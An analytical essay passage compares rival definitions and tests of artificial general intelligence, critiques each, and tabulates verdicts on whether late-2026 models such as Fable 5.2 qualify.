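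The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a more radical objection in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A large enough table, listing a good reply to every possible message, could pass any written test without being intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible messages of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that this is beside the point, because the example shows that intelligence is more than producing the right output. He is right about the concept of intelligence, but a test only needs to provide good evidence of it. If no physically possible machine can pass by looking up its answers, the table is no reason to distrust the test.

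Another commenter on Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition shifts during the article. Chen and colleagues begin with what humans can do, but respond to the objection that language models have no bodies by calling it biased towards humans. They point out that Stephen Hawking's disability didn't make him less intelligent. This is a good reason to leave movement out of the definition, but it also means they were never quite applying the standard of "almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do".

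Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*) dispute the conclusion itself in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that general intelligence has always meant flexibility and reliability in new situations, and that high benchmark scores don't establish either. In one experiment they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

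They criticise attempts to redefine AGI in economic terms, but some of their own evidence is economic. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few companies earn a meaningful return from it. Slow adoption could explain both even if the models were generally intelligent. Their evidence about limited information is more relevant, although it concerns older models.

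### Measuring speed of adaptation instead

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would drop the term AGI because they think that even human intelligence isn't general. They argue that evolution adapted humans to a narrow range of tasks, and that we don't notice the tasks outside it. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant only in comparison with other people, because an ordinary computer program can beat him easily. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answer that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of any of these.

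This part of the dispute is largely about what "general" means. If generality is a matter of degree, as Goertzel holds, people can be more general than Deep Blue without being able to learn everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Skills that developers built in don't count, as in Chollet's definition of intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues differ from Chollet in not wanting to use human performance as the benchmark.

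However, "speed" can mean different things, such as learning in less time or from fewer examples. Suppose a person learns to sort laboratory slides in an hour from 20 examples, and a machine learns in five minutes from 2,000. The machine learns 12 times faster but needs 100 times as many examples, so a laboratory with only 50 labelled slides could train only the person.

Goldfeder and colleagues also leave the word "useful" undefined, though they mention economic value and social agreement as possible ways to define it. If they chose economic value, their list of tasks would depend on the market, as economic definitions of AGI do.

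Chen and colleagues take almost the opposite view of learning. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who reached it in a year. The two are equally good at chess, but the faster learner would probably be better at picking up a new game.

### Would most people pass?

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post from October 2025, objects that many of these standards exclude most people, even though people are the usual example of general intelligence. Almost nobody could do anything any human can do, because that requires Einstein's physics as well as everyone else's best skill. The post suggests the name "baby AGI" for a system that solves new problems at a level well within the human range, and concludes that such systems already existed.

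Most of the non-economic definitions are also open to the objection that many people would fail them. To get full marks on *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, a person must be "highly proficient", which a university degree doesn't guarantee. The Competent level defined by Morris and colleagues requires matching the median skilled adult at most tasks, which few people can do.

A median threshold can be demanding when it applies to every faculty at once. Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the median in any of the ten faculties as a significant weakness. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would have no significant weakness. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about 9% of people would have none.

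The objection also applies to economic definitions. No individual outperforms other humans at most economically valuable work, and hardly anyone could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Nilsson defended his employment test by observing that humans do all the jobs on his list, but no single human does all of them. This is a problem when someone treats failure as evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence. A threshold used only as a milestone, such as a $100 billion profit target, implies nothing about the intelligence of people who miss it.

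Lowering the earnings threshold creates another problem, because narrow programs can then pass. Almost any adult could earn $10 on Mechanical Turk, but so could a program that only labels images. Unlike the program, the adult could learn to do many other things. One reply to the post therefore proposes comparing AI with the median person after a month of training for each task. Most people could meet such a standard on many tasks, while the labelling program would fail nearly all of them.

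Another commenter replied that a good definition *should* exclude most humans, because the most interesting things humanity does are beyond most people. Such a definition makes more sense for someone who wants a warning about powerful AI than for someone who wants to know whether a machine is generally intelligent.

### The verdicts on late-2026 models

Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He tested a leading model, Fable 5.2, against this definition by asking it to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this, so the task was probably unfamiliar to the model. Fable 5.2 read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games without help.

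Fable also planned a business that would tell equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, using public records from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if it came from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before launch, so he didn't learn whether the model could run the company. When he asked for an online version of a famously hard literature course, the first attempt was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

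Mollick's verdict was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He chose and judged the tasks himself, so this is one expert's opinion rather than a measurement. The table lists it with the other verdicts.

| Definition | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks on ten abilities | No official score for 2026 models; GPT-5 had 57% |
| *Levels of AGI* | Median skilled adult on most tasks, for "Competent" | Models of about 2024 fell short; later ones need a new rating |
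| Burnell and colleagues | A profile of ten faculties, compared with adults | Undecided, for lack of tests |
| Chen and colleagues | The evidence we accept for individual people | Yes, since at least February 2026 |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexible and reliable in new situations | No, judging by earlier models |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Can learn to beat humans at any human task | Not shown |
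| "Baby AGI" | Solves new problems within the human range | Yes, since at least October 2025 |
| Mollick | As good as most experts at most computer tasks | Almost |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most valuable work | Not shown; Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41% of Remote Labor Index projects |

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Subasioglu and Subasioglu suggest that rival definitions of AGI may answer different questions that happen to use the same word. One way to check is to ask two people who disagree what they expect a model to do next. If they expect the same thing, more testing won't settle their argument.

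Chen and colleagues had already given the label AGI to models older than the one Mollick called "almost" AGI. They could accept everything he reported about the literature course and reply that intelligent people can also design dull websites. They and Mollick disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Maudlin also disagrees with them about what intelligence means, because he would deny that right answers alone could ever make a machine intelligent.

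Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the testable prediction that a model's performance will fall when a task differs even modestly from its training. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against a sweeping version of this claim, but the failures of newer models at Epoch AI's own work suggest that some of the problem remains. Testing the same models on invented jobs would provide better evidence than either.

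Arguments about memory often mix questions about words, such as whether a notebook counts as memory, with questions of fact, such as whether a model with a notebook can keep improving at a job for six months. An employer could answer the second question by running a six-month trial.

Some decisions don't depend on whether a model qualifies as AGI. Seven months before releasing his definition, Hendrycks wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that "AGI" was not a very useful term. They advised governments to watch for three abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. A model with any of these could threaten national security even if it couldn't fold clothes and so didn't qualify as AGI.
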